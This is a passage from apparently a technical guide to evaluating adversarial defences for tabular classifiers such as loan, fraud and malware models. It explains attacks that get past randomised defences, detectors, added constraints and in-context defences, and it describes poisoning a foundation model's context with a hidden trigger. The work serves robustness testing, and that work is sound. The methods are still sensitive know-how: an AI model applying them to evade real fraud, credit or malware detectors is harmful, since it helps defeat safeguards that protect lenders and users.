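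Random defences need a different tool. If a defence blanks out a few fields at random before each prediction, one gradient reflects one random choice, and the next may point somewhere else. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws r₁, …, rₙ of the randomness:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f(x;r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x;r_n)}{n}.$$

Here f(x; r) is the model's output for the input x when the random choice is r.

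An attack on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, needs both BPDA and averaging over the random deletions. ME-Net's designers used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the deletions. Tramèr and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35% under the designers' attack and 15% when they averaged 40 gradients at every step. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same type of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Adding ME-Net therefore made the network weaker, probably because the attack that generated the training examples did not average over the deletions either.

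The attack has to do the averaging within each step. Another random defence blends each image with others. Its designers ran several separate attacks, averaged the finished results, and reported about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

Randomness can also introduce errors. One of the thirteen defences misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on each try, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence misclassified it. A lender who adds randomness to a credit model has the same problem if applicants can reapply, so the threat model should include the number of attempts they get.

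### Clipping, trees and adversarial training

An attack on a tabular defence has to process the record in the same order as the lender's software. The applicant edits some fields, and formulas fill in others. The resulting submitted record must satisfy the constraints and the budget. The software then preprocesses the record and passes it to the model.

**Input clipping** replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose the lender clips loan amounts at 35,000 and an applicant asks for 38,000. The gradient for the amount is zero, because the model receives 35,000 whether the request is 38,000 or 37,000. BPDA lets the attack lower the amount until it falls below the limit, where changes to it affect the model's output. The attack must compute the instalment from the amount requested, not from the clipped amount, or the two won't match in the application. Clipping doesn't change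 values within the limits, which probably explains why it made no difference in FraudBench.

**An ensemble with trees** combines models that have gradients with models that don't. The attack has to judge every candidate by the whole ensemble's output, but it can use gradients from only some of the models to choose how to change the input. Suppose the ensemble averages the probabilities of rejection from a neural network, a set of boosted trees and a logistic regression, and rejects anything above 0.5. If the trees stay at 0.7, the attack succeeds once the other two average less than 0.4, so it may never need to fool the trees. In FraudBench, one random search changed about ten times as many predictions of such an ensemble as of the boosted trees alone, which suggests that the models that are easier to fool can shift the average enough to change the decision.

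If the trees block the attack, the evaluator can run MOEVA, which needs only the ensemble's output, or train a smooth network to imitate the trees. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on XGBoost's predicted probabilities for network-traffic records. They attacked this network and then submitted the altered records to XGBoost. With an ℓ∞ budget of half a standard deviation, the attack changed 64.7% of the predictions on one dataset, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size. They let the attack change every field and enforced no relations between fields, so many of the altered records may be impossible. An evaluator could instead use the imitating network only for the backward pass, as in BPDA, and run every forward pass through the real trees.

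**Adversarial training** adds no component for the attack to get round. It chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the loss on the worst records that an attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training usually leaves the gradients usable. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in the version by Mądry and colleagues, and their attacks did not contradict its claims. But in practice the inner maximum is only as good as the attack used to search for it. The evaluator therefore has to generate new examples against the finished model and include a kind of attack that the training did not use. For example, if the lender trained on small changes to every field, the model may still be weak against a large change to one field, and the attack should try such a change if the claimed threat model allows it.

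### Getting past a detector

A detector rejects records that look suspicious, whatever the classifier says about them. Let D(x′) be its suspicion score and τ the threshold above which it rejects. A successful record x′ has to meet four conditions:

- The classifier gets it wrong.
- The detector accepts it: D(x′) ≤ τ.
- It is feasible: every constraint penalty pᵢ(x′) is zero.
- It is within the budget: d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

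Projection can enforce the budget. The other three conditions can be combined by subtracting a penalty for each violation from the classification loss, but this can make the attack choose a record that the detector rejects over one that succeeds. Suppose the loss is the margin m(x′), the score of the wrong class minus that of the right one, and the detector's threshold τ is 1. Records A and B are both feasible. A has a margin of 5 and a suspicion score of 3, so the detector rejects it. B has a margin of 0.5 and a suspicion score of 0.8, so it succeeds. If the penalty is the excess over the threshold, A scores 5 − 2 = 3 and B scores 0.5, so the attack chooses A.

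The loss becomes consistent if the attack gets no credit for a margin beyond some small κ:

$$J(x') = \min\big(m(x'),\,\kappa\big) \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\, D(x')-\tau\big) \;-\; \mu \sum_i p_i(x').$$

With κ = 0.5 and λ = 1, A now scores −1.5 and B still scores 0.5. For any positive weights λ and μ, J cannot exceed κ, and it reaches κ only if the record is misclassified by that margin, accepted and feasible.

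The weights still affect whether the attack finds such a record, because the terms can conflict. Reducing the loan might fool the classifier, but the detector might flag a small loan over a long term as unusual. If λ is too low, the attack ends on records that fool only the classifier. If it is too high, the attack stays close to the original record, which the detector accepts but the classifier labels correctly. The constraint penalties can also conflict with the other terms, but they don't always. A detector that has learned what genuine loans look like will probably flag an incorrect instalment, so correcting it helps the record satisfy the constraint and pass the detector.

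An example from image recognition shows how much the weight λ matters. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector for images unlike those the classifier was trained on, and includes attacks on the classifier and detector together at several values of λ. The table gives the percentage of images that were both misclassified and accepted, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images. ResNet-50 and Swin-T are image classifiers.

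| λ | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (detector ignored) | 77.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.25 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| 0.5 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 26.2 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 21.6 |

At its best setting, the attack that takes the detector into account leaves the detector almost useless. An evaluator who tried only λ = 2 on ResNet-50 would have reported a success rate of 26.2%, much lower than that of the attack that ignores the detector.

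Several methods reduce the dependence on λ. One is to attack in stages, fooling the classifier first and then, once the margin reaches κ, the detector. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a defence with a separate detector for each class. Only the predicted class's detector has to accept the image, but the attack used by the defence's designers had tried to satisfy the detectors of all the wrong classes at once. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

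The attack can also imitate a genuine record, as the attack on Roth's detector did. A loan model with a single output has only one score to match, so it would make more sense to match one inner layer's values to those of a real loan that both the model and the detector accept. MOEVA could avoid weighting the terms against each other by treating the suspicion score as a fourth objective, alongside misclassification, distance and the constraint penalty.

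### Added constraints as a defence

In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one defence designed specifically for tabular data. That defence, which Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds constraints to make records harder to alter. It takes two important features that the attacker can change and adds a column that is 1 if exactly one of them is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. A valid record must have the correct value in this column.

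Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average term is 42 months. A loan of 15,200 over 36 months has a 1 in the new column, because only the amount is above average. If the applicant lowers the amount to 14,800, the column must change to 0. The rule has no useful gradient. Every important feature also appears in several such columns.

The attacker in this test knew the model, the added columns and the new rules. Simonetto and colleagues compared the defence with retraining the model after adding MOEVA's adversarial examples to the training data. In both cases, the attack's perturbation budget was four times the one used to generate the retraining examples. The table shows the percentage of records for which each attack succeeded.

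| Model | Attack | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | CPGD | 9.85 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| Loans, neural network | MOEVA | 97.48 | 85.20 | 80.43 |
| Botnet, neural network | MOEVA | 100.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Loans, random forest | MOEVA | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 |
| Botnet, random forest | MOEVA | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 |
| Malware, random forest | MOEVA | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 |
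| Phishing, random forest | MOEVA | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 |

Using both defences together reduced MOEVA's success on the loans to about 77% for the neural network and 0.77% for the random forest.

In these results, the added constraints appear about as effective as retraining, but the attack was not really designed to defeat them. Simonetto and colleagues used the same attacks as before and added the new rules to the other constraints, so the search had to find the right value for each added column, as if the applicant filled it in. In practice, the lender's software computes those columns from the submitted record, so they are always right. An attack that recomputed them after every change, as CAPGD does with the instalment, would satisfy the new rules automatically.

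The distance limit may cause an even bigger problem. The botnet data have 756 features, and the formula that Simonetto and colleagues give for the size of the defence selects 19 important ones, which form 171 pairs, with each feature in 18 of them. If one feature crosses its average and the others don't, 18 columns change by 1. This is an ℓ2 distance of √18, or about 4.24, which exceeds the attack's whole budget of 4. On the loan data, the same formula selects five features. Moving one across its average changes four columns, which is a distance of 2, when the budget was 0.2.

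If the experiments counted the added columns in the distance, as they did the one-hot columns, the defence left the attacker almost no way to move an important feature across its average. Changes made by the defender's own software would count towards the attacker's distance. The fall from 100% to 0% on the botnet data could then come largely from the way the experiment measured distance. A fair test would leave the added columns out of both the search and the distance, and recompute them before each prediction. Any remaining robustness would come from what the model learned from the extra columns.

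The retraining results don't have this problem, because retraining leaves the features and the distance unchanged. But in every row except the first, MOEVA both generated the training examples and carried out the test. The drop from 100% to 0.80% on the botnet data is therefore strong evidence of resistance to MOEVA, but weaker evidence of resistance to other attacks.

### Training on records that could not exist

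Feasible adversarial examples are slow to generate. AIMED, an attack that edits real Windows malware and runs the result to check that it still works, takes about 45 seconds per example, while PGD takes 0.002 seconds. A defender would save most of that time if training on PGD's impossible records also protected against real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this on text, botnet traffic and malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, and got a different result for each.

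For text, the attack that needs little compute scrambles letters, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. On film reviews, training on scrambled words raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.49% to 9.34%, while training on TextFooler's own examples raised it to 17.72%. Training on scrambled words for four times as long still left accuracy below 17.72%.

For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which keeps related features consistent. None of the records PGD generated for training satisfied the feature constraints, but networks trained on them classified every FENCE example correctly on all three datasets. On one of those datasets, the undefended network had classified none of the FENCE examples correctly.

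The malware model was a random forest, tested with AIMED. The table gives the share of AIMED's altered files that the forest still classified as malware.

| Training examples added | Files still recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| PGD | 76.83% |
| MOEVA, without constraints | 75.35% |
| MOEVA, with constraints | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 95.24% |

Increasing the number of low-compute examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. The records MOEVA generated satisfied all the written constraints but still did not help, so feasibility in the feature space was not enough.

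Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by measuring whether two attacks push a record in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. PGD and FENCE scored between 0.88 and 0.97, and both relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. On malware, none of the attacks that need less computation scored above 0.39 when compared with AIMED. AIMED's changes were also far larger, and many of them affected features that MOEVA hardly touched, those describing the system functions a program uses.

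Part of the failure on malware may simply be that the PGD examples didn't fool the forest in the first place. A forest has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated those examples against a separate neural network. This doesn't explain why MOEVA's examples were no better.

FENCE used the botnet network's gradients, while AIMED used only the malware model's output. Neither attack was adapted to the new training. The perfect score on botnet traffic therefore covers only one gradient attack, which is a weak basis for trusting the defence. TabNet withstood CAPGD on the same type of traffic but not an evolutionary search, so running MOEVA against the PGD-trained networks would be an obvious next test.

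### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained on a huge number of artificial tables before it is given any real data. To classify a new loan, it takes that loan and a set of labelled loans, called the context, and predicts the new loan's label without further training. A defender can therefore change the context instead of the model's parameters.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025, revised 2026), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, called adversarial in-context learning. They divide the context into five parts and attack the records in one part, using the other four as context. They then replace those records with the adversarial versions, keep the correct labels, and go on to the next part. The process repeats for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original record, so no record in the context moves further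 than the defence budget of 0.3.

The attacker in the tests had access to the model's parameters and the whole context, and had a larger budget of 0.5. The table shows accuracy in per cent for TabPFNv2, one of the two defended models.

| Data | Context | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Original | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| Loans | Hardened with CAPGD | 55.8 | 42.0 | 14.7 |
| Loans | Hardened with CAA | 60.4 | 49.3 | 41.2 |
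| Phishing | Original | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Phishing | Hardened with CAPGD | 95.6 | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| Phishing | Hardened with CAA | 96.2 | 96.1 | 69.4 |

The phishing results show why an evaluator should test a defence against more than the attack used in training. With the context hardened using CAPGD, accuracy is 94.7% under CAPGD itself. Under CAA, which adds an evolutionary search, accuracy falls to 25.9%, practically the same as with no defence.

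Hardening with CAA protects better, but CAA is also the strongest attack in the test, so it is again unclear whether the 41.2% on loans would hold against a stronger one. That figure is well above the 12.0% that TabPFNv2 reached when Djilani and colleagues updated its parameters instead of its context, but well below the 69.9% of TabTransformer, a conventional network trained adversarially. Access to the context gave CAA the right gradients and scores, but the attack did not exploit the model's use of examples. An attack aimed at this defence might choose a loan in the context that has the desired label, then change the new record so that the model's internal values for the two match.

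Keeping the context secret helps in some cases. Djilani and colleagues prepared attacks with only a tenth of the context and used them on the undefended TabPFNv2 with its full context. On loans, accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 9.2% when the attacker had the exact context. Secrecy gave little protection on the intensive-care data, where accuracy was 36.9% compared with 30.8%.

None of these tests covers an attacker who tampers with the context. Nassiri and colleagues altered ten of the 2,000 network-traffic records in a context, giving each the same artificial pattern and the label "benign". When they added the pattern to malicious traffic, a newer version of TabPFN classified 95.9% of it as benign, and TabICL, the other model that Djilani and colleagues defended, classified 99.7% as benign. They did not test a defence. If outsiders can add records to a context, for example by taking out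 loans that later become part of it, the threat model for an in-context defence has to include this kind of tampering too.

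## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it far too high. Suppose a lender's defended model correctly rejects 1,000 applications but would accept 120 of them after feasible changes within the perturbation budget. The true robust accuracy on these applications is 88.0%. If the evaluator's attack finds only 30 of the 120, the measured figure is 97.0%.

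The output doesn't mark the other 90 records as weak, but the evaluator can run checks on the attack itself, starting with those that take the least work. Most of the checks come from Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following their list mechanically because a useless defence could probably pass every item on it.

### Start with the undefended model

The attack should first break the same model without its defence. If it can't, its failure against the defended model isn't evidence that the defence works. This check catches coding mistakes, a mask that freezes the wrong fields, and a search budget that is far too small. CAPGD would have failed this check on the botnet traffic, where it left the undefended TabNet's accuracy unchanged while an evolutionary search reduced that accuracy to zero.

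The evaluator can use the same idea to locate a fault, by removing the parts of a defence one at a time or by fixing a randomised defence to a single random draw. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that still fails once the randomness is fixed is probably not working correctly.

This check can't detect problems that the defence causes. In the invented case, the attack might break 600 of the 1,000 records on the undefended model and still miss 90 weak records on the defended one. Feature constraints also make a failed check harder to interpret, because even an undefended model may be hard to fool if applicants control few of the fields that matter.

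### Follow the attack's objective

An attack should improve the quantity it optimises. The evaluator can check this by plotting that quantity over the run for a few records, then double the number of iterations. If the longer run succeeds on more records, the shorter one had not converged.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) repeated the ten-step PGD test of one ensemble defence and measured a robust accuracy of 48%, which fell to zero with 100 steps. The CAPGD experiments also used ten iterations. A short run is easier to justify with CAPGD because it tunes its own step size, but doubling the number of iterations takes only seconds.

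For a constrained attack, the loss and the penalties need to be plotted as separate curves. CAPGD's objective can rise only because the penalties shrink, even if the model gets no closer to a wrong answer.

Convergence shows only that the attack has stopped improving. In the invented case, doubling the iterations might find the same 30 records. A flat curve can also mean that the gradient is zero, so the evaluator should restart the attack from other points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts work well.

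### Raise the perturbation budget

If measured robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack is at fault, as in the STG results on the loan data.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble, compares two versions of the self-tuning attack Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the model's probabilities. The other uses the difference between the two class scores (logits) from which the model computes those probabilities. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with budgets in 255ths of a pixel's full range.

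| Model and loss | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, all marks, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, all marks, score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only, score difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

The cause is rounding. For one image, the network's scores were 49.2 and −48.6, and the computer rounded the resulting probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the probability minus the correct label, here 1 − 1 = 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

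None of these networks had a defence, so gradient masking can arise from ordinary training. They also had only two classes, like most loan and fraud models. The usual score-based loss in Auto-PGD divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Two-class models have no third score, so the ballot study dropped the division.

For the network trained on clear marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack never rises with the budget, so a check for rising accuracy would miss the fault. The fault is visible in the last column, where the accuracy is 100%. That is impossible with a budget of 255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other.

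*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews two more findings, both from 2025, of gradient masking in well-regarded defences. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. Defences that clean images with diffusion models lost their apparent robustness once attackers computed the gradients correctly.

### The unlimited budget when some fields are frozen

For images, an unlimited attack should reduce accuracy to zero, because it can replace the input with a picture of another class. A loan applicant can't replace the whole input if their credit history is fixed. The model may reject someone with a recent default whatever amount, term and purpose they enter, so even an unlimited attack on those three features may leave accuracy above zero.

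Write M(x) for all the feasible records that the attacker could reach from x with no limit on distance. The accuracy that remains under an unlimited attack should be

$$\text{floor} = \text{share of records } x \text{ on which the model is right for every member of } M(x).$$

Suppose permitted edits of any size could make the model misclassify 640 of the 1,000 invented applications. Accuracy under attack should then fall to 36% as the budget grows and stay there. If it levels off at 60%, the attack is failing to find permitted edits that would work on some applications, and if it falls below 36%, the attack is making edits that aren't permitted.

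The evaluator can estimate the floor by copying the amount, term and purpose from accepted applications into a rejected one, recomputing the instalment and rerunning the model. If the model accepts the altered application, a feasible change exists for that record, and any failure of the unlimited attack there is due to a fault in the attack.

These large changes test only the attack. Someone who asks to borrow 1,000 dollars instead of 30,000 may be a better risk, so the model may be right to change its answer.

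Pintor and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. Their attack edits a program's file without changing what the program does. Even with no limit on the size of the edits, it failed on three of the ten files they checked. They treat such failures as evidence of a bad attack because they assume that an unlimited attacker can reach every class. But the edits had to preserve what the program does, so those three files may have had no version that would evade detection.

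### Compare attacks one record at a time

An adaptive attack uses more knowledge than a static one, and a white-box attack uses more than a black-box one, so the better-informed attack in each pair should break at least as many records as the other. If the static or black-box attack breaks more, the evaluator should look at the records that only it broke.

Carlini and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of gradient masking when a gradient attack does worse than a gradient-free one. On tabular data, categorical features, equations between features, and conflicting penalties can also stop a gradient attack, even when the model's gradients are not masked. Either way, the gradient attack needs improvement.

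A more direct test replaces the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The attack performed about as well with noise, so the real gradient was helping it little. An evaluator could do the same with CAPGD, leaving the repair step, mask and budget unchanged.

Agreement between gradient and black-box attacks is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) cites such agreement as a sign of genuine robustness. Of its black-box attacks, Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% of the files with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump on 18.7% with an average of 1,923. But Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, so these attacks may have stopped too early to reveal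 masking.

As in CAA, the final score should count a record as broken if any attack broke it. Let cₐ(i) be 1 if the model is still right about record i after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(i).$$

Suppose a second attack on the invented applications breaks 50 records, 12 of which the first attack also broke. The first attack alone leaves 97.0% of the records unbroken, and the second alone leaves 95.0%. Together they break 30 + 50 − 12 = 68 records, leaving 93.2% unbroken.

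The overlap can also be used to estimate how many weak records there are in total. The second attack found 12 of the first attack's 30, or 40%. If the 50 records it found are also 40% of all weak records, there are about 50 / 0.4 = 125, close to the true 120. This assumes that the attacks succeed independently. Real attacks tend to find the same easy records, which makes the estimate too low. If the overlap were 25 instead of 12, the estimate would be only 60.

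### One fraud model with scores of 0.774 and 0.002

Combining attacks makes sense only if they share a threat model. Zeng and colleagues ran two black-box attacks on an XGBoost model trained on anonymised card transactions. The model's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Only 0.17% of the transactions are fraudulent, so ranking them at random would also give a PR-AUC of about 0.002.

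Zeng and colleagues report an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 for Square Attack but do not state a budget for HopSkipJump, so it is unclear whether the two matched. HopSkipJump normally looks for the nearest record that gets a different decision, however far away that is. One public version, Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.HopSkipJump*, has settings for the type of distance and the number of iterations but not for the perturbation budget, ε. Such an attack has an unlimited budget unless someone discards the distant results afterwards.

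Both scores could therefore be right, one for small changes and the other for changes of any size. Square Attack may also have missed records that a better attack could flip within 0.1. It flipped two records in total over three runs.

HopSkipJump was not always stronger than Square Attack. XGBoost scored 0.060 under HopSkipJump and 0.037 under Square Attack on the IEEE-CIS transactions, and 0.185 and 0.179 on the loans. The HopSkipJump figures come from only two runs on the transactions and one on the loans.

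The card data also provide few frauds for testing. Zeng and colleagues kept a tenth of the transactions and tested on a fifth of those, which leaves about ten frauds in each test set. To compare the attacks fairly, an evaluator would measure how far HopSkipJump moved each record and restore the original wherever the distance exceeded 0.1.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into measurements that a program can make while a gradient attack runs.

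| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Approximate the faulty component, as in BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over the variation, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point |
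| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model that the attack used, but not the real one | Include every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator computes the first two indicators on about ten inputs before the main run, and the next three afterwards. If the main attack still fails and the other indicators don't explain why, the evaluator finally runs the unlimited attack.

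Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven image defences with faulty evaluations, and every evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After they applied the remedies, robust accuracy fell to 9% or less for all seven defences, in one case from 95% to 1%. They also tested two controls, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under PGD and an adversarially trained one with 48%, and neither triggered any indicators.

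The PGD code in four widely used attack libraries had a fault called silent success, in which the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different point that fails. In the MalConv test, this affected 12% of the files. The measured robust accuracy was 26%, and returning the best point found would have reduced it to about 14%.

CAPGD can make a similar mistake by discarding a feasible record that the model already misclassifies. It saves the record with the highest objective, which may have a large loss and a small constraint violation. A constrained attack should therefore check the record at each step for misclassification, feasibility and distance, and keep any that passes all three.

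The indicators cover known faults in gradient attacks, and Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator triggers. The indicators also don't apply directly to MOEVA, although an evaluator can check whether its best records are still improving in the last generations. Tree-based models will trigger the first indicator almost everywhere.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

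Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. For a neural network with a linear last layer, the test works like this:

1. Take a test input and generate many altered versions well inside the perturbation budget, along with one or more exactly at its edge.
2. Run them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
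3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this input.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the unaltered input. Each edge point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Repeat for many inputs. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.

The new network keeps nearly all of the defence's layers, so anything in those layers that hinders the attack on the real model should also hinder it on the new network.

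The test must also be hard enough. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search with about as many model queries as the attack uses. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is strong. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search still succeeds much less often at that point, the attack passes.

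They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that later attacks all showed to be flawed. Eleven of the evaluations failed. One attack scored only 4% on the test, which they traced to layers of the network that kept changing during the evaluation. When they froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

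The test missed the flaws in two evaluations. In one, the evaluators had set a sound attack to move inputs away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted network makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, so this error never appeared in the test. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder.

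A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. The planted examples are inputs that the detector accepts in the first version and rejects in the second, where the attack has to trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

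For loans, the planted points should be feasible records. The program would change the amount or term, recompute the instalment and keep the result if it lies at the edge of the budget. The test would then also catch an attack that can fool the model but can't satisfy the instalment formula. Zimmermann and colleagues expect evaluators to build variants of the test for defences that their version doesn't fit. A forest has no last layer to retrain, so the test would have to be constructed differently for it.

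### Finding the true answer by exhaustive search

For some tabular models, the evaluator can find out exactly which records are weak. Suppose the application form accepts amounts from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars in steps of 25, two terms and 14 purposes. With everything else fixed or computed, each applicant has

$$1{,}561 \times 2 \times 14 = 43{,}708$$

possible applications. A program can generate them all, discard those outside the budget and ask the model about the rest. If none succeeds, the record is robust under the stated rules. The method works on any model, whatever its gradients look like.

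Adding a self-reported income from $0 to $200,000 in steps of $100 multiplies the number of combinations by 2,001, to about 87 million per applicant.

Even then, a sample can expose a weak attack. In the invented case, an exhaustive search of 100 randomly chosen records would find about 12 that can be flipped. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 20%, so robust accuracy would lie between 80% and 93%, below the 97.0% estimated using the attack.

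### Exact attacks on decision trees

Gradient attacks fail on decision trees because of the trees' thresholds, but those thresholds also make an exact search possible, even over continuous fields. If a forest compares the loan amount with 40 thresholds, these divide the range into 41 intervals, and the search needs to test only one value from each.

Computed fields add more thresholds. At 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is 0.03321 times the amount, so a threshold of 300 dollars on the instalment is equivalent to a threshold of about 9,032 dollars on the amount. The evaluator adds these equivalent thresholds to the list and searches as before.

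With several mutable fields, the intervals multiply, and a solver can replace the full enumeration. Let z be 1 for the leaf that a record reaches in a tree and 0 for the tree's other leaves, and let v be the amount that a leaf adds to the score. The solver looks for the lowest possible score,

$$\min \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell} v_{t\ell}\, z_{t\ell} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{\ell} z_{t\ell}=1 \text{ for every tree } t.$$

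Further constraints ensure that the same feasible record within the budget could reach all the chosen leaves. If higher scores mean rejection and the minimum score is still above the rejection threshold, no feasible change within the budget can get the loan accepted.

This could settle whether a forest that withstands MOEVA is robust or only hard for the attack to search. It could also show whether Square Attack's 0.774 reflects the XGBoost model's true resistance to changes of up to 0.1. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the forest, so it may run out of time on some records, which then count as unresolved rather than robust.

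### Certified bounds and mistakes in the proofs

For neural networks, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the model's answer is the same everywhere in a region around a record. The share of records with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a verifier proves 840 of the invented applications robust and the two attacks together break 68, then

$$84.0\% \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le 93.2\%,$$

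and 92 records remain unresolved.

This bound holds even if the verifier ignores feature constraints, because those constraints can only raise the true figure. But it may be very loose, since a single impossible record that fools the model prevents a proof. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof covers only the records tested, not next month's applicants.

Verifiers can be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests them on 26 small networks, each trained to have ten planted adversarial examples. It keeps the 206 examples that two strong attacks failed to find. The attacks were PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, the standard suite by Croce and Hein. In the two networks examined closely, the planted examples were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the decision boundary, while the perturbation budgets were 0.5 and 0.2. Few networks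 outside a test would have adversarial examples this hard to find, but the result shows that even a very large search can miss them.

Three established verifiers wrongly certified some of these networks as robust around inputs with a planted adversarial example. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 19 of 20 inputs to vision transformers. The other two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared software that contained a false assumption about one kind of layer, which its developers have since corrected.

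The annual verifier competition has adopted the idea. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed a proof probably had a bug. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), only some of the problems have planted counterexamples, so a verifier can't do well just by never claiming a proof. A simpler test is to attack the certified records too. If the attack breaks any of them within the region that the proof covers, the verifier has a bug.

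## Interpreting a small drop in accuracy under an adaptive attack

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications that its defended model ought to reject. The model rejects 700 of them with no attack and 665 under an adaptive attack, so its accuracy falls from 70.0% to 66.5%. A drop of 3.5 points looks like good news for the defence, but it counts only the 35 applications that the attack broke. A fuller account puts every application into one of four groups:

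- The model accepted it even before the attack: 300.
- The attack found a feasible change that got it accepted: 35.
- The attack ended on a record that breaks a rule: 400.
- The attack ended on a feasible record that the model still rejects: 265.

The usual scoring merges the last two groups into 665 correct answers. If W of the n records are wrong from the start and the attack breaks B more, then

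$$\text{clean accuracy} = 1-\frac{W}{n},\qquad \text{robust accuracy} = 1-\frac{W+B}{n},\qquad \text{drop}=\frac{B}{n}.$$

The drop is small whenever B is small, and B can be small for reasons unrelated to the defence. A poor model gives few correct answers for the attack to overturn, and an attack that keeps producing invalid records can't overturn any. Even the 265 feasible failures may include applications that a better attack would have got accepted.

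### Six explanations for the same number

| Explanation | In the loan case | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
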